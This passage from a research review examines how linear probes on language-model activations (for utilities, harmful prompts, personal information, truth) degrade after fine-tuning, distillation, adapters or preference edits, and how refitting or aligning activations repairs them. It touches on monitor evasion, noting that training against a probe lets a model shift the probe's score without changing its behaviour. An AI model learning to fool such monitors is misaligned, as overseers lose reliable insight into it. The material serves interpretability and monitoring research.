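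Li, Chen and colleagues reran the maze training on Qwen3-4B in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) and got a minimum cosine across layers of −0.948, close to the original −0.947. But Africa warns that the cosine is strongly negative in early layers for every model, because the two tiles are different emoji. The minimum may therefore come from a layer where the cosine has little to do with reward.

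The more relevant part of their study compares a good-versus-bad direction before and after the training. They used a different maze task, in which an unavoidable wind carries the model onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. They tried to predict the reward remaining in the episode from the model's reading on the direction and simple facts such as its position. The direction's share of what the prediction could explain rose from 3.3% before training to 37.6% afterwards. In a version where the model was told its score change as a number, the share rose from 3.7% to 30.1%.

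The model's behaviour also depended more on the direction after training. When Li and colleagues removed the direction at three layers, the difference between the model's actions after good news and after bad news shrank by about 2% before training and 19% after training.

The direction's reading can depend on how the model learned of an outcome as well as on the outcome itself. In some runs, a message announced in advance where the wind would carry the model. A direction fitted on those runs worked much worse on runs without the announcement, even when the model had received the same score report in both. Its advantage over guessing fell to 24% of its original size when tested before the maze training, and to 40% when tested after it. Replacing a good announcement with a bad one in the transcript reversed the average reading, while changing the report of where the model had landed had little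 effect.

Li and colleagues fitted a new probe direction to each version of the model and compared the two. The comparison suggests that training made information about future reward easier to read, but it doesn't show that this information could have been read with the old direction. The result also comes from only one training run.

These directions measure something other than utility. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* objects that, under the definition used by Han and colleagues, a model counts as doing badly merely because it represents itself as failing at its task, which tells us little about whether it will then cheat, give up or do something else. Similarly, a model could be doing well at a task it would have declined if given the choice, and a direction that tracks success would give that task a high reading.

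The two training experiments also cannot show what happens to a probe when training reverses a preference the model already held. Jiang and colleagues trained preferences among random words, and Han and colleagues attached rewards to emoji picked for being neutral. The models had little reason to prefer one item over another beforehand, so there was no strong old preference that a direction could still track after training.

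## Why a probe goes out of date, and what refitting it can show

When a frozen probe fails on a retrained model, as the original probe did on the sadistic Qwen model, the failure doesn't show what the training changed. The new preferences may be absent from the activations, or they may be there in a form the probe's old weights don't fit. Most evidence on how probes go out of date comes from probes for properties other than utilities, such as harmful requests, personal information and truth. That evidence shows how training changes activations.

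### Rotation, offset and relocation

Suppose that in the original model, an item's activation is u · d₀ plus unrelated information, where u is the item's utility and d₀ is a direction of length 1. The probe's weights w point along d₀. After training, the activation might be

x₁ = u · d₁ + c + unrelated information

where u is now the new utility, d₁ is a new direction and c is a vector that is the same for every item. The frozen probe's score becomes

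w · x₁ + b = u (w · d₁) + w · c + b + noise

As the direction rotates, the first term shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to 87% of its original size at 30 degrees and zero at 90. The noise doesn't shrink, so the ranking becomes less accurate, and past 90 degrees it reverses. The term w · c shifts every score by the same amount, like the shift of 3 in the four-item example, which makes a fixed cut-off wrong but doesn't change the ranking.

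Training can also move the information to a different token or layer. The term with u then disappears from the activation the probe uses, and researchers have to look for the information elsewhere.

Training seems to erase the information altogether only rarely. In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to an updated model's activations, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the accuracy the frozen probes had lost.

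### Large rotations, small losses

In October 2026, Tsatsos directly measured rotation and its effect on probes. The probes separated safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a collection whose safe prompts contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos fitted them to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

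In each model, the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones gives a direction. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. Yet the frozen probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. (An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.)

One reason is that a moderate rotation costs little. If the scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two equally wide bell curves whose centres are s standard deviations apart, then

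AUC = Φ(s / √2)

and a rotation by an angle θ reduces the separation s to s · cos θ. On the reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-14B, a newly fitted probe has an AUC of 0.923, which corresponds to a separation of 2.02. The direction had rotated by 31.2 degrees, so the old probe should keep 86% of that separation, or 1.72, and have an AUC of 0.889. Its measured AUC was 0.903.

On all four reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

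For example, suppose the averages for safe and unsafe prompts differ by (1, 0) in the base model, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. If the difference becomes (1, 0.6) in the successor, the direction has rotated by 31 degrees, but the old probe separates the prompts exactly as well as before. A new probe can do better only because it also uses the second coordinate. If prompts of the same kind vary equally along both coordinates, the new probe's separation is 1.17 times the old probe's, so the old probe achieves 86% of the new one's separation, which matches the cosine of 31 degrees. If the standard deviation along the second coordinate is twice as large, the new probe's separation is only 1.04 times the old probe's, and the old probe achieves 96% of it.

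The extra separation is tentative, because it comes from four models and doesn't appear consistently in the chat models. But the size of the rotation clearly predicted poorly whether a probe still worked. Distillation also rotated directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median, by similar amounts.

Comparing the weights of two fitted probes can make the rotation look larger than it is. On the reasoning models, the cosines between old and new probe weights were 0.71 to 0.80, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the differences between averages. As with probes for different layers or personas, a low cosine between weights doesn't mean the probes' scores disagree.

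### Why adapters often break probes

Duan's June 2026 study is less reassuring. Duan tested frozen probes for four safety-related properties on two small chat models after twelve kinds of update. The tests covered six layers and five versions of each probe, for 2,520 cases in total. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantisation caused a large drop in 1% to 3% of cases. Low-rank adapters did so in 43% of cases, or 54% when the adapter was trained for a quantised model. AUC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven adapter cases and in no quantisation cases.

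The amount of training can't explain why these probes did worse than those of Tsatsos, since distillation on 800,000 examples is a much heavier change than a small adapter. The property being probed matters more. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, but probes fitted on XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, had them in only 8%. Even if all the large XSTest drops came from adapters, they would make up about 12% of the adapter cases, so the two studies roughly agree on XSTest.

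Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as whether a text contains someone's phone number, may occupy directions with little variation, which training displaces easily. If so, a utility probe might still rank broad topics correctly after an edit but lose the finer distinctions within a topic. This prediction is a guess, since the study didn't include preferences.

The purpose of the training does not reliably predict which probes will break. An adapter trained on refusals left the XSTest probes fairly stable, while one trained to remove personal information did the most damage to the probes for personal information.

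The training method may matter too. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried successors trained only with reinforcement learning and found that their activations had barely moved. The frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. These models are therefore a weak test of whether a probe still works after activations change.

### Offsets

In a second test, Tsatsos used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. At their default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. But the AUC for separating them from toxic prompts changed by no more than 0.042. This looks like an offset, because the scores rose much more than the ranking changed.

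With utilities, an offset can be harder to recognise because it may differ between topics. If training lowers the probe's scores for all mathematics tasks by 2 and leaves the scores of fiction tasks unchanged, the ranking changes. The probe could have stopped measuring utilities accurately, or the model could have acquired the preference that the developers wanted to create.

### Tokens near the answer

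*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that the effect of training depends on which token a probe uses. The study covers six base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Each model judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock fitted probes for authorship to one version and applied them to the other, standardising each version's activations separately so that a simple offset couldn't affect the result.

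At the tokens of the text itself, the probes' separation fell by at most 0.15 on average, in the same units as s above. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For a probe with an initial separation of 2, a drop of 0.15 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a drop of 1 lowers it to 0.76.

Many probes at the text tokens already had the maximum measurable score, which could hide a loss. On short chat messages, the probes scored below that maximum, but the largest loss was only 0.16.

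Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. At a middle layer, swapping activations at the text tokens barely changed the answers, while swapping them at the tokens after the text transferred essentially the whole effect of fine-tuning. In the lower layers of one model, the text tokens also carried part of the effect.

In another experiment, which resembles a preference edit, Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages improved, while its answers about chat messages became systematically wrong. The probes at the text tokens barely changed. Training on a two-way question can therefore change a model's answers without much changing how it represents the text it is judging.

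Gilg and colleagues chose tokens for their utility probes at the end of the user's turn or just before the reply, which are also close to where the answer forms. Training may therefore change the activations at these tokens more than at the tokens of the task. The comparison isn't exact, because Laubrock's prompts end with a question about the text, while a utility probe's prompt contains only a task.

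A probe on the task's own tokens might give stable predictions for longer, but if an edit changes only the processing after the task, those predictions would still reflect the old preferences. Researchers could fit one probe on the task's tokens and another on later tokens before the edit, then compare how their predictions change. The drawback is that averaging over the task's tokens gave a noticeably less accurate probe on Gemma.

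### Preference edits change the labels

The most important difference between these studies and a preference edit is that the edit changes the correct labels. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful before and after an update, so researchers can refit a harm detector by running the old prompts through the new model and reusing the old labels. After a preference edit, the old utilities are no longer correct, as with the geometry problem in the four-item example, so a probe fitted to them would learn the old ranking.

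Refitting a utility probe requires asking the edited model the forced-choice questions again. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used 12,500 comparisons per model to fit utilities for 500 items.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured how much changed labels can matter. They moved probes between different models, which is a larger change than editing one model. For properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, their best probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing. For sycophancy, meaning whether a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, logistic probes fitted to the target model had an AUC of 0.82, while those moved from another model had 0.62. For a simpler probe, based on the difference between two averages, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

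Part of the problem was that the models gave in on different prompts. This disagreement accounted for 98.3% of the simpler probe's loss on one shared subset, where the probe's direction still worked almost perfectly, and 31% of its loss over all prompts. A probe can do badly on a changed model just because it is scored against different answers. For utilities, the similarity baseline measures how much those answers differ.

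Checking a frozen probe takes far fewer questions than refitting one. If the frozen probe predicts the edited model's choice in 70% of 400 random pairs, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. Researchers can learn more from each question by choosing pairs where the probe's predictions differ from the old utilities, because those pairs show whether its predictions match the new preferences.

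### What refit and frozen probes can show

If a refit probe predicts the new utilities of held-out items, the new ranking is decodable from the edited model's activations. This doesn't independently confirm that the model now values the items differently, because researchers fitted the probe to the answers they want to explain.

The assembly training could have made a narrow change that leaves each outcome's internal value v(o) alone and adds a correction c · f(o) only when the model compares options. The new utilities would then be v(o) + c · f(o). If a linear probe with weights w_v can recover v, and another with weights w_f can recover f, then a probe with weights w_v + c · w_f will recover the new utilities. The refit probe would therefore succeed even though the activation for a single policy hasn't changed.

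As a control, researchers can fit a second probe from the original model's activations to the new utilities, without asking any new questions. If this probe predicts the new utilities as accurately as the refit probe does, the refit probe's success is no evidence that training changed how the model represents the items. For the sadistic Qwen model, this control would show whether the refit probe's correlation of 0.71 depended on any change in the activations.

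A refit probe would be even less informative if its prompts included the forced choice, because it might detect only the answer the model was about to give. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probes on the last token of a multiple-choice question predicted the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.995. Utility probes avoid this problem by using one item at a time, though an activation just before the reply may still show whether the model is about to refuse the task.

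A frozen probe provides stronger evidence than a refitted one when it succeeds, because nobody fitted it to the new answers. If its scores change in step with the utilities, training has changed how the model processes a single item. This may have happened with the misaligned Llama character.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses frozen probes for this kind of independent check, but for beliefs rather than preferences. The researchers fitted truth probes to 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. After training on invented documents, Qwen3-14B began to treat unrelated made-up names as real. The gap between its belief in real and made-up entities fell from 87 percentage points to 31 in its answers, and from 30 to 10 on the frozen probes.

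The gap in belief between real and made-up entities narrowed in both the answers and the probe readings. In the answers, it narrowed because made-up entities became more believable. In the probe readings, it narrowed mainly because belief in real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while belief in made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. If the researchers had refitted the probes to the new answers, they would probably have missed this difference.

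A frozen probe's failure could mean that the direction rotated too far, that the information moved to another token, or that the edit changed only how the model compares items. If a refit probe succeeds at the same token and layer, the information is available there, so it is less likely that the frozen probe failed because the information moved. If the original model's activations predict the new utilities much worse than the edited model's do, the edit probably changed how the model represents the items as well as how it compares them.

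A frozen probe also loses its value as evidence once developers use it as a training target, because the model can learn to change the probe's score without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with probes for harmfulness.

### Repairs without new choices

Researchers can sometimes adjust the edited model's activations so that the old probe works again. The simplest repair is re-centring, which subtracts the edited model's average activation m₁ and adds the original model's average m₀:

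w · (x₁ − m₁ + m₀) + b

This changes every score by the same amount, so it can make an old cut-off usable again but can't improve the ranking. The averages should come from texts like those the probe will score, because scores can shift between collections of text even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection.

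Aligning the activations can also undo a rotation. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. The frozen probe then scored the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them, where repair meant restoring at least half of the lost AUC or bringing the AUC back above 0.70. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to their original level of about 0.86. The probes got much worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of prompts, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations on the same prompts.

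Alpman and Altun aligned different models using 600 neutral sentences. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the centred activations of the two models for sentence i, their method looks for the map R that minimises

Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

but allows only maps that preserve lengths and angles, apart from dropping directions that the sentences don't cover. More flexible maps matched the sentences better but transferred the probes less well. They shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the direction that the probe needed.

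Another approach is to describe each activation by its angles to a few hundred reference examples and fit the probe to those angles. If training rotates all activations together, the angles stay the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that such probes degraded less than standard ones after the model was trained further on refusals. When moved between models, they kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over guessing.

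They also failed badly in one case. On GPT-OSS-20B, a probe for whether a mathematics solution would be correct had an AUC of 0.52, while a probe fitted to that model reached 0.785. Alpman and Altun found that their own approach gave an AUC 0.11 to 0.19 higher than this one.

Re-centring can improve the ranking when a probe uses angles, because an angle depends on where the zero point is. Alpman and Altun raised the AUC of a single-layer version from 0.43 to 0.61 by centring the activations, on a test for prompts that try to override a model's instructions.

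None of these studies tried to repair a utility probe. A preference edit adds a problem because alignment removes differences between the old and new models, including the change in preferences. Suppose an edit reverses every preference by flipping the sign of one coordinate, so that an item at 2 moves to −2. A frozen probe on that coordinate correctly shows the reversal. If researchers then align the models using the same items, the best map flips the sign back, and the repaired probe predicts the old preferences. Angles to reference items have the same weakness, because flipping one coordinate for every item leaves the angles between items unchanged.

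Neutral sentences reduce this risk, but they may cover too little. A map fitted to centred activations from 600 sentences can preserve at most 599 dimensions, while a Gemma activation has 5,376. If sentences about history and geography hardly vary along the direction that carries preferences, the map may lose that direction. Alpman and Altun gained about 0.02 in AUC by using unlabelled texts from the same domain as the task, but for a preference edit, such texts would be the most likely to cancel the change researchers want to measure.

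As a compromise, researchers could align the models on tasks whose utilities the edit did not change, then test the repaired probe on other unchanged tasks before applying it to the tasks the edit targeted. They would still need some new forced choices to find out which tasks had not changed, but fewer than for a full refit.
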